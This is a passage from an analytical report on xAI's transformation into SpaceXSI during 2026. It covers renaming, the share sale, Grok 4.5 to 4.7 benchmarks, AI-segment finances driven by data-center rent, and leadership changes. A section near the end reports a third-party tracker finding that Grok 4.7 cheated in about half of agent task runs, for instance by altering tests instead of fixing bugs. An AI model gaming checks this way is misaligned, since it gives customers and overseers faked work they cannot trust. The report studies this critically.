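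Someone without a background in AI can do much of the work of running such a team. A manager has to recruit specialists, give them clear instructions and check their work, for example by giving two doctors the same questions and seeing how often they agree. An engineer from Starlink may be good at this. Deciding which subjects are worth the money is harder, because it depends on what the current model gets wrong and whether more examples would fix it. Garabedian needed advice on that decision from the post-training researchers, whose leader had recently left.

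The team may also have shrunk. xAI had about 1,000 annotators after the cuts of September 2025, when it promised to hire ten times as many specialists. In June, Bloomberg wrote of "hundreds of experts". Bloomberg may have been counting only the specialists, so the figures don't prove further cuts, though they also show no sign of the rapid growth xAI had promised.

### From xAI to SpaceXSI

In early May, Musk said xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and SpaceX's AI products would carry the name SpaceXAI. Some news sites began using the new name immediately. The company's X account announced the official change two months later, as Moon (2026) reported on 7 July in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

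The name SpaceXAI lasted three months. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents. That day, Musk and five other technology leaders signed a voluntary White House pledge in which companies building the most advanced models agreed to internal controls and outside audits. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI.

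Musk announced the change to SpaceXSI in a reply to an X user who had suggested the name. "Yes, we will make that change," he wrote, without giving a date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Until then, the term covered the same technology as before, so the new name did not mean that the AI division had built anything more capable. By November, The Information was calling the division the SpaceX Super Intelligence group.

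The important legal change had happened in February, when SpaceX bought xAI and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. Such a subsidiary is still a separate company that can sign contracts, hold permits and borrow money. Its creditors normally can't collect from the parent unless the parent has guaranteed the debt. Dissolving xAI would mean transferring its contracts, debts and permits to SpaceX or another SpaceX subsidiary.

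In May, Musk said he planned to dissolve xAI as a separate company, but SpaceX doesn't seem to have done so right away. Its prospectus of 1 June still described setting up a management team at xAI, and on 9 June Kim sued the two companies separately. Constantin describes the change of 6 July as a new name and logo. A company can adopt both without being dissolved, so the rebranding doesn't show that xAI had legally ceased to exist.

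The change made little difference to shareholders, because SpaceX already owned all of xAI and included its results in the AI segment. In practice, xAI had also stopped operating independently before it lost its name. By May, it had a president from Starlink and shared its finance chief with SpaceX.

The merger mattered more to the people xAI wanted to hire. Startups attract researchers partly with shares that could multiply in value. After February, xAI could offer SpaceX shares, which were safer and easier to sell but had less room to grow. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can hardly become a hundred times more valuable, as a successful young startup sometimes does. Thinking Machines could still offer startup shares, which may be one reason it hired so many of xAI's staff.

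### The June share sale

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each, and they began trading on 12 June. Tully had estimated that paying $60 billion in stock for Cursor would dilute existing shareholders by about 3.5 percent, which implies that SpaceX was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. This was well above its $1.25 trillion valuation in the February merger, but below the $2 trillion or more predicted in some April reports.

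The price was far below the $527 a share that SpaceX used in the merger, evidently because SpaceX had since split each old share into several new ones. The two valuations imply that it had about five times as many shares in June as at the merger. If the split was five for one, an investor who had exchanged an xAI share for SpaceX stock held about $97 worth at the sale price. The xAI executives who took cash in February had received $75.46 a share.

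SpaceX told investors that it could compete for a market worth $28.5 trillion, and that AI made up 93 percent of it. This figure, called a total addressable market, is an estimate of what all possible customers might spend, and no company expects to win all of it. AI's share is about $26.5 trillion, not much less than the yearly output of the US economy. A market that large is hard to imagine unless AI takes over much of the work that companies now pay people to do, which was the aim of the Macrohard project.

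AI was a much smaller part of SpaceX's existing business, bringing in about 17 percent of revenue in 2025 even with X's advertising included. The AI segment's revenue of $3.2 billion was about one eight-thousandth of the market that SpaceX described.

The share price depended heavily on AI, though less than the sales pitch did. In February, xAI accounted for a fifth of the merged company's value. The same fraction of $1.7 trillion would be $340 billion. If investors still valued the rockets and Starlink at $1 trillion, they were paying about $700 billion for the AI business, almost three times its price in the merger. In the four months since February, xAI had lost most of its remaining co-founders and dozens of researchers.

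Tully, SOC Investment Group and the PitchBook analyst Granda all had doubts about SpaceX as an investment. Those doubts still applied despite the size of the market, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing for the same customers with better products. SpaceX's prospects depended more on whether it could build models that those customers would choose, and the near disappearance of its pre-training team was a bad sign.

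SpaceX answered that its competitors couldn't easily copy its speed of construction, its supply of posts from X or its rockets. It could also point to Anthropic's rent, which at the full rate came to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

The rent was the strongest part of this answer because it didn't depend on Grok. But Anthropic could end the lease at short notice, and leasing earns only a small part of what AI customers spend. SpaceX needed models that people would pay to use to justify its largest claims, and the company that had to build them had lost many of its best researchers.

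## The Grok models released after the overhaul

The AI division had lost most of its pre-training team by June 2026, but it still released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. In August it nearly caught up with its rivals, as Nicolls had wanted in his April memo, but by December it was well behind again.

The best independent measure of this is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines several benchmark results into one score. In mid-April, soon after the memo, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were tied for first at 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which puts the index's margin of error at one point. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 49. Its successor, Grok 4.3, scored 53 at the end of the month (Artificial Analysis, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3*, 2026).

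Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared. In June, it gave more weight to work done by agents, and Grok 4.3's score dropped from 53 to 38 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each row below therefore compares a Grok model with a leading rival on the same version of the index.

| Date, 2026 | Grok model | Score | Leading rival | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
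| Mid-April | Grok 4.20 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 8 |
| Early July | Grok 4.3 | 38 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 22 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 2 |
| Early December | Grok 4.6 | 31 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 34 |

The gap was 22 points in early July because the new version of the index emphasized agents, which were xAI's weak point, and because Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 in the meantime.

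### Grok 4.5 closes most of the gap in coding

Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, according to Musk. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that the division trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips.

The main change was Cursor's role in the training. The two companies started from a new pre-trained model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*.

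Reinforcement learning came next. A model learns little from a task it always solves, because every attempt gets the same score and training has no basis for favoring one behavior over another. Cursor therefore needed problems that even the best models often failed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the exercise. Cursor says some of these exercises would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Even if that is exaggerated, the method directly addressed the poor training data that Musk's managers had reportedly found in March.

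Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and elsewhere compared it with Opus 4.7. The comparison was fair, since Grok 4.5 finished only two points behind the newer Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had by then ranked its Fable models above Opus, so Grok 4.5 was close to Anthropic's second-best family.

Grok 4.5 did better in coding, where xAI had been furthest behind. Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents measures a model together with the software that runs it. Grok 4.5 scored 76 in Grok Build, as the division's coding agent was then called, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code, according to Artificial Analysis's *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). An average task cost about $2.50 with Grok, $5.07 with GPT-5.5 and $11.80 with Fable 5. Grok's tokens were cheaper, at $2 per million for input and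 $6 for output, and it used less than a third as many as either rival.

In March, Musk had hoped to catch up in coding by the middle of the year, and by this measure he nearly did. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within two days of Grok 4.5, and the Chinese company Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) imply that Grok 4.5 fell from fourth place on the main index to about seventh in just over a week.

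Cursor also found that it had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an old copy of its own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, the company's coding test. It left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and said it had removed the data for future models. Artificial Analysis uses other tests, so the mistake is no reason to doubt the scores above.

On a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 answered 52 percent of questions correctly, up from 35 percent for Grok 4.3. Wrong answers also rose, from about 16 percent of all questions to 26 percent, because Grok 4.5 declined to answer less often. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 54 percent, up from 25 percent. Artificial Analysis notes that this is common in larger models, but it fits badly with Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking".

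### Grok 4.6 reaches the leading group

Grok 4.6 was probably the same size as Grok 4.5. SpaceX hasn't published its parameter count, but according to 0dev, a site of machine-written summaries, Musk said that Grok 4.7 had 2.1 trillion parameters, 40 percent more than Grok 4.6. If that is right, Grok 4.6 had 1.5 trillion.

Grok 4.6 improved because the division trained it for longer, using better engineering data and an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The division then trained the model on sample questions with prepared answers, a stage Grok 4.5 helped improve, and finished with reinforcement learning.

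Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Opus 5. Grok 4.5 would have scored 56 on the August scale, so Grok 4.6 improved on it by five points, not by the seven-point difference between their published scores. The scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also risen by two points each since July.

Grok 4.6 again got its best results in work by agents. Only Opus 5 beat it on a test of professional tasks from real occupations, and it was among the top two in a simulation of customer service at a bank. On long office projects, it needed about 53 steps per task, compared with 103 for Opus 5, although Opus 5 did better work. Artificial Analysis (2026) concluded that SpaceX was back at the frontier. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) also put SpaceX, along with Meta, back among AI's "elite ranks".

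SpaceX charged the same price per token for Grok 4.6 as for Grok 4.5, but the average cost of a task in the index rose from $0.31 to $0.84, presumably because the new model used more tokens. For comparison, Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". It took almost six.

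### Grok 4.7 improves, but so do its rivals

The division built Grok 4.7 on a new and larger pre-trained model. Reinforcement learning lasted longer and concentrated on problems that take many hours, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. The price per token stayed the same. The company published these results, where higher is always better:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
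|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, software | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, office work | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long terminal tasks | 37.6% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey, legal work | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
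| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on every test and nearly doubled its predecessor's score on long terminal tasks, which suit a model trained to work independently for many hours. Fable 5.1 still scored 20 points higher on those tasks and won four of the seven tests. Musk's prediction was wrong even if "current" referred to models available in August, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already out and beat Grok 4.7 on two tests.

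The table mostly leaves out OpenAI's best model. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a revised version of the index with 53 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 47, according to Artificial Analysis. Comparing Grok 4.7 with Sol therefore made Grok look stronger. Grok 4.7 trailed Astra on EEBench, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). But on GDPval, which measures professional work, Cursor reported a higher score for Grok 4.7 (1,695) than for Astra (1,542), with Fable 5.1 ahead of both (1,735).

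Most of these figures come from the company, but Artificial Analysis has tested Grok 4.6 independently. It measured 1,538 on AA-Briefcase, where the company reported 1,546, and 17.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the company reported 20.3 percent. The company's figures are a little high but not misleading.

Grok 4.7 was still good value for customers who could accept slightly worse work. It cost $4.69 per task on CursorBench 4.0, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1 at their most expensive settings.

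### Behind again by December

The leading developers extended their lead in the autumn. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 on a much harder version of the Intelligence Index. Grok 4.6 scores 31 on the current version, below the median of 43 for models in its price range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*.

The 34-point gap in December was 17 times the gap in August, but the two aren't directly comparable because the December tests were harder, and harder tests spread models further apart. Grok 4.6 did poorly on some of the new tests, completing only 2.9 percent of a set of scientific research tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal and scoring 21.5 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of a very difficult exam.

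Grok 4.7 should do better than Grok 4.6, judging by the September results. But even a 16-point gain, as large as the jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, would put it at 47, 18 points behind Fable 5.2.

Another index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra's earlier record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The record had previously been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take more than four months. The leaders made that gain in about two months, while Grok 4.7 remained the division's newest major model.

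Grok 5 was supposed to change this. SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May described it as "currently being trained" at Colossus 2, in a passage that Willison quoted. More than six months later, SpaceX still hadn't released it. SpaceX was also writing new training software for Grok 5 and may have restarted the training run, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean the run was in trouble. But it left the division with only updates to Grok 4 to compete with new generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

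Musk's product plans suggest that he knew Grok was behind for some purposes. In August the division launched Grok Bot, an assistant that can split a job among several AI agents. Musk reportedly said in October that Grok Bot would send some tasks to other companies' models, including Claude. SpaceX would be choosing to pay a competitor for that work. Because Grok's tokens cost much less than Claude's, it would have little reason to do so unless Claude was clearly better at those tasks. Cursor has long offered rival models too, but this is weaker evidence because programmers choose the model there and may simply prefer one they know.

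Sending the work elsewhere would still be sensible, because few customers care which company trained the model as long as the job gets done. But it is hard to reconcile with a claim that Grok had caught up.

### How much the April changes explain

Nicolls's reorganization can explain only a small part of Grok 4.5. The model's pre-training data ends in January 2026, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, and pre-training reportedly finished in May. So xAI had probably chosen the model's size and design before the April memo or very soon after it. Better training software can't have helped much either. Musk said in late May that the first version of the new program was not quite finished, so xAI must have pre-trained Grok 4.5 on the old, slow software.

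Cursor better explains the progress in coding. It had already built Composer 2.5, a coding model that rivaled GPT-5.5 at a lower price, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Its engineers therefore knew how to do the later stages of training, which was useful to xAI, whose head of post-training had left by June. Cursor's data was also added after pre-training, just before Grok became much better at coding.

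But Cursor was only partly responsible for Grok 4.5's performance. Composer 2.5 specialized in coding, while Grok 4.5 also did well in finance, law and customer service. Its much better factual knowledge probably came mostly from a larger pre-trained model, which depended on xAI's researchers and its enormous supply of chips. Some of the people who did that work had left by the time Grok 4.5 came out.

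Without Cursor, the division's July release would probably have been a larger and more knowledgeable Grok that was still mediocre at coding. Cursor would have had a very good coding model without xAI, but would have found it much harder to build a general one.

Nicolls deserves some credit for continuing to release models while so many people left. His decision to give code its own post-training team probably made it easier to work with Cursor, since the joint project had an obvious place in the organization. SpaceX hasn't published who did what, so his contribution is difficult to assess further.

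Grok 4.7 is a fairer test of the new organization because its larger pre-trained model was probably trained mostly after April. It shows that the division could still complete pre-training after losing most of the people who had worked on it. Any gain from faster training software would also be more likely to appear in this model. But rivals were improving at least as quickly, so doing better than the old xAI was not enough to catch them.

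### Refusing dangerous requests and cheating on tasks

The company's safety claims for Grok 4.7 are mainly about misuse. Deutscher reported that the company said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity.

SpaceX had explained such refusals when it described Grok 4.6's biology safeguards. Before starting a task, the model checks the files and the stated purpose. If a user claims the research is harmless but the files contain dangerous material under misleading names, Grok often detects the mismatch and refuses, according to SpaceXAI. Because LatchBio is an outside evaluator, its results are more useful than those of a purely internal test.

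The published figures still warrant some caution. SpaceXAI released its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and five days later corrected the results of four tests, including HackerBench and one on self-harm. Correcting them publicly was good practice, but customers might already have relied on the original figures.

The emphasis of xAI's model cards has also changed. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published just before Nicolls's memo, assessed the model's safety under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. The stated main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to describe capabilities, though it still covers safeguards. Other companies also advertise in their model cards, but the shift is consistent with xAI having no publicly known head of safety after Jimmy Ba left.

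Grok 4.7 often cheated on legitimate tasks, which is a separate issue from whether it refuses harmful requests. In early December the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

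An agent cheats when, for example, it is asked to fix a bug and instead changes the test that would have detected it. Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach this behavior when the check on an agent's work has a loophole. Grok 4.7 was trained for longer than its predecessor with reinforcement learning on very difficult tasks, where honest solutions are rare and exploiting a loophole is especially valuable. This may explain the result, but nobody has published evidence of the cause.

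Training Grok 4.7 to check its own work wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model that checks only whether the tests pass will accept a solution that passes them by cheating.

Grok cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same 25 scenarios, and the difference of 50 percentage points is far too large to dismiss. The sample is small, however, and doesn't show that Grok cheats on half of its ordinary work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, cheating in 62.8 percent of runs. Google has a large safety staff, so the lack of a head of safety at SpaceX can't be the whole explanation for Grok's result. SpaceX doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the findings.

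The result also raises the possibility that cheating inflated Grok's benchmark scores, since many coding tests rely on automatic checks that a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. There is no evidence that this happened on the tests in the September table, and their designers try to prevent it. The risk to customers is more immediate, because SpaceX sells Grok 4.7 for projects that last hours with little supervision, where a person is least likely to notice that the agent has faked part of the work.

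## The AI division's results and management after SpaceX went public

In the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment overtook Starlink in revenue and made an operating profit, although Grok would soon fall well behind its rivals again. Most of its revenue came from companies that rented SpaceX's computers to run their own models.

### From a large loss to a small profit

SpaceX has reported results for two quarters since its shares began trading. The table compares them, in millions of dollars, with results from the last quarter before Nicolls became president. Costs are revenue minus the operating result.

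| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 |
| AI costs | 3,287 | 3,818 | 7,129 |
| AI operating result | −2,469 | −1,257 | +431 |
| AI capital spending | 7,723 | 15,828 | 16,444 |
| Connectivity operating profit | 1,188 | 1,656 | 2,367 |

The segment's revenue more than tripled in the second quarter, and its loss halved. Its adjusted EBITDA turned positive, at $1.15 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This measure excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, so it overstates the profitability of a business that spends most of its money on chips. SpaceX cautioned in August that the segment needed sustained investment to become profitable, according to ICT Business (2026).

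One quarter later, the segment had an operating profit of $431 million, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). SpaceX now called the segment Super Intelligence, and its revenue was more than nine times the $813 million of a year earlier. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that SpaceX as a whole had an operating profit of $2.79 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion, after a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. Net income was $4.4 billion, so at least $1.6 billion came from items outside the ordinary business, such as investments or tax.

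Starlink, SpaceX's connectivity segment, still earned about 85 percent of the company's operating profit. Its revenue of $5.25 billion was less than the AI segment's $7.56 billion, but its operating margin was 45 percent, compared with 6 percent for the AI segment. The rocket business roughly broke even.

The AI segment's margin was thin because its costs nearly doubled from the second quarter to the third. The increase was $3.3 billion, equal to two-thirds of the additional revenue. SpaceX attributed the rise in costs over the past year mainly to continued construction of computing infrastructure. It had also taken on Cursor's costs in mid-August.

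Investors reacted differently to the two reports. SpaceX's shares closed at $108.27 the day after the August results, down from $125.33 and below the $135 at which the company had sold them in June, according to The Primer Desk (2026), a little-known blog that examined the second-quarter filing in detail. After the October results, the shares reached about $153 in late trading.

### Where the revenue came from

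In the second quarter, new agreements to rent out computers brought in $1.6 billion, more than 60 percent of the AI segment's revenue. Nearly all of that $1.6 billion seems to have come from Anthropic. SpaceX disclosed that one buyer, "Customer B," accounted for 19.5 percent of its total revenue, which would be about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) took the buyer to be Anthropic, and no other known tenant was paying close to that much.

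Everything else in the segment, including X's advertising and all subscriptions, brought in about $960 million, up from $818 million in the first quarter. That 17 percent growth in three months, though good for an established business, was less impressive for a company trying to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the rent, the segment would have had another very large loss.

The third quarter is harder to divide. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing split the segment's revenue into just two parts, $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". The second part combines rent with Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions and other sales. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new rental agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but a rough estimate of each is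 possible from what else is known:

| Source of third-quarter AI revenue | Millions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lease | 3,750 | Three months at the full rent |
| Cursor | 260 to 400 | 48 days at $2 billion to $3 billion a year |
| Advertising on X | 538 | Reported |
| Everything else | 2,870 to 3,010 | Remainder |

The Cursor estimate uses the annual revenue implied by Tully's analysis of the purchase price, so it may be too low if Cursor has grown quickly since. Even if annual revenue were twice as high, Cursor would have contributed less than $800 million.

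The remainder must include subscriptions to Grok and X, licenses for X's data and the fees that developers pay to use Grok. But in the second quarter all of these, plus advertising, came to only about $960 million. They would have had to at least triple in three months to account for the remainder. Other tenants, or additional capacity for Anthropic, more likely supplied most of it. In August Johnsen, the finance chief, said that some of the deals already announced with Google and Anthropic would start to ramp up later that quarter or in October.

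Rent was therefore at least half of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter, and probably around 70 percent.

Grok's own contribution is the most important missing number. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts that use of Grok, measured in tokens, tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July, according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). That is encouraging, but tokens are a poor guide to revenue because an agent can use hundreds of times as many as a person asking a question, and some go to people who pay nothing. SpaceX's two-part split doesn't separate Grok's subscriptions from X's, or show what Cursor earned after the purchase and whether Grok covers its running costs.

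### Why the rent says little about Grok

The results are strong evidence that SpaceX can build and operate data centers that others want to use, but not that customers prefer Grok to Claude, because Anthropic runs its own models on the computers it rents. If anything, Anthropic needed the computers because so many people preferred Claude.

The new profit also depends heavily on Anthropic, a competitor. Without Anthropic's $3.75 billion, and with the same costs, the AI segment would have lost about $3.3 billion in the third quarter, and SpaceX would have had an operating loss of almost $1 billion. These estimates somewhat overstate the losses because SpaceX would have saved some electricity and might have found another tenant, though it has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone rents them.

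Musk expects this shift to continue. He said in August that the share of SpaceX's computing used to train Grok would fall to perhaps 10 percent. If he meets his target for the end of 2027, that share could still be close to a gigawatt, several times the power of Colossus 1. Grok could therefore have more computing than before even as it became a smaller part of the business.

### Will the tenants stay?

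SpaceX's named tenants are Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models. Google's lease costs $920 million a month and runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to the Primer Desk. SpaceX told analysts in August that it had signed another $6.7 billion in rentals in the first few weeks of the third quarter. That revenue covers only six months, and the computers become available from October.

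The Anthropic and Google leases would bring in about $75 billion over their full terms, but SiliconANGLE put contracted sales from the agreements signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion. The difference is probably due to the notice clauses. Either side can end these agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count only on payments a tenant can't avoid. Under the Anthropic lease, neither side could give notice for the first three months, which ended in August.

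The Primer Desk contrasts the tenants' freedom to leave with SpaceX's commitments to buy equipment, which it says SpaceX can't cancel. The blog is right about this mismatch, and SpaceX has in effect bet that computing prices will stay high. But short leases can also help SpaceX. If computing becomes scarcer, SpaceX can end a lease or threaten to, and charge more, though tenants can likewise leave or threaten to, and pay less, if it becomes plentiful.

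Musk argued that old chips would keep their value for longer. He told analysts that the supply of memory chips, which he considered the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20 percent a year, while demand was growing by 200 percent or more. He gave no source for the demand figure. He also expected smaller models to keep improving until even an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, might do work comparable to a human engineer's. However, better small models would also let customers do the same work with fewer chips, so this point supports Musk only if people respond by using much more AI.

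Johnsen added that SpaceX's new computers were paying for themselves in less than a year, which may not be far off. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs probably draw about 500 megawatts, so the $15 billion a year it pays is roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, about 15 months of rent would cover the $37.6 billion that Forethought estimates a gigawatt on the ground costs over five years. If Johnsen is right, SpaceX needs a tenant for only a year or so to start making a profit, which makes the short leases much less risky. But a tenant can leave after a few months, and SpaceX would then have to find another that would pay as much.

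Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, raised a broader objection in an interview with the technology writer Ben Thompson on 22 October. He argued that the boom in AI investment ultimately requires businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI products and services. SpaceX's known tenants are all AI developers. They can pay rent with investors' money for a while, but eventually the money has to come from their own customers. If those customers are mainly other technology companies that depend on the same boom, a fall in investment would hurt them all, and SpaceX would lose several tenants at once.

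SpaceX's filing can't settle this question, because it doesn't identify the tenants' industries or show how much revenue comes from outside the technology industry. Even a full list of tenants would not be enough, because Moffett's argument depends on who pays tenants like Anthropic, which is itself a technology company. The research firm Gartner is also pessimistic about the whole industry. It estimates that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will have at most $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue, according to EconoTimes.

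Moffett and Musk are partly talking about different periods. Musk has good evidence that computing was scarce in 2026, because companies were signing leases at high prices before the machines were ready. Moffett questions whether that demand can last for the life of the equipment. High rents also encourage other companies to build more computing capacity.

A critic interviewed for Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) accepted the rent was good in the short run, but said in the long run it was "not as good a business as having a great large language model". This is probably right, since a company has more control over its prices when customers can't get its model elsewhere. But SpaceX didn't have such a model to sell in 2026.

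### Spending ahead of the revenue

SpaceX raised its planned spending on data centers in the autumn. In August Johnsen had told analysts to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. Capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent of it for AI. On 20 October he said spending would rise to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). That would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about as much as the $85.7 billion SpaceX had raised in its share sale.

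SpaceX could afford its spending for the moment. It had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, helped by the share sale and a $25 billion bond issue, part of which went to repay an earlier loan. But it burned through $16 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion (The Information, 2026). Gerut cites an analyst forecast that SpaceX's debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. The AI segment can report an operating profit while still spending more than it earns, because most of the $16.4 billion it spent on chips and buildings in the third quarter will count as a cost in later years.

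Management expected revenue to rise just as quickly. Johnsen predicted that annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, which would require about $8.3 billion in December. Musk said SpaceX would achieve this "if we basically did nothing".

The known contracts fall slightly short of that figure. SpaceX's revenue averaged about $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Google's lease should add $0.9 billion a month and the six-month agreements another $1.1 billion on average, for a total of $6.9 billion a month, or $83 billion a year. More leases, new Starlink customers and a full month of Cursor could make up the difference. But the calculation treats the six-month agreements as if they lasted all year, so December's figure could overstate what SpaceX will earn in 2027 unless it renews or replaces them.

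Musk went further and said that SpaceX now expected $1 trillion in actual revenue in 2030, a year earlier than it had projected before the share sale. That is about 17 times the third quarter's annualized revenue, and the existing leases fall far short of supporting it.

### Rocket and Starlink executives take over the data centers

In August, an analyst asked Musk how SpaceX's experience with rockets and satellites helped it build data centers. Musk replied that data centers were "a trivial problem" compared with large reusable rockets, and likened SpaceX's entry into the business to the New York Yankees playing a little league team.

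Within about a month, The Information reported that he had replaced several leaders of the data-center team with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite-internet businesses. The changes followed "some civil engineering concerns", according to people familiar with the matter. Little else is publicly known about the concerns, including whether they involved a real danger, a delay or simply work that had to be redone.

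The change fits Musk's belief that people who can build rockets can build anything less difficult, which is partly justified. SpaceX has built launch pads and very large factories, so its rocket executives have managed heavy construction before. They are also used to finding bottlenecks. But soil and drainage differ between sites, and engineers can't test a building's foundations the way they test a rocket by flying it. The new leaders would still need experienced civil engineers, and the authority to slow a project when those engineers ask.

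Musk's schedule would make it difficult to slow down. He wanted SpaceX to go from 1.4 gigawatts of computing in June 2026 to closer to 10 than 5 by the end of 2027. He planned projects with 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, assuming about a quarter of them would be late. Planning for delays and having more power than chips is sensible, because idle chips cost far more than idle generators. But the division also has to manage many large construction projects at once, soon after losing several of the people who had been running them.

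### Who runs the division in December 2026

Nicolls was still president of the AI division in early December 2026, eight months after his appointment. That is a long tenure for a leader of the division.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, had become chief product officer. He was a natural choice because Cursor had helped with Grok 4.5. His appointment also gave Cursor's staff a representative in senior management, which should help SpaceX keep the engineers it had paid so much to acquire.

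Neither Nicolls's job nor Truell's is primarily scientific. Truell knows more about training models than Nicolls did when Nicolls arrived, but mostly about training models for coding. The division still had no publicly known chief scientist.

The division also legally remained a separate company, despite Musk's plan in May to dissolve xAI. By late October, its terms of service named it as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company.

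Nicolls's authority over the AI division's biggest decisions is less clear. Musk, Shotwell and Johnsen presented SpaceX's results in August and October, and they answered the questions about rent, construction and how much computing Grok would get. Companies often leave such presentations to their top executives, so Nicolls's absence doesn't mean he had lost influence. But Musk also intervened directly in the data-center team, and decisions about how many chips to rent out affect Grok as much as anything its researchers do.

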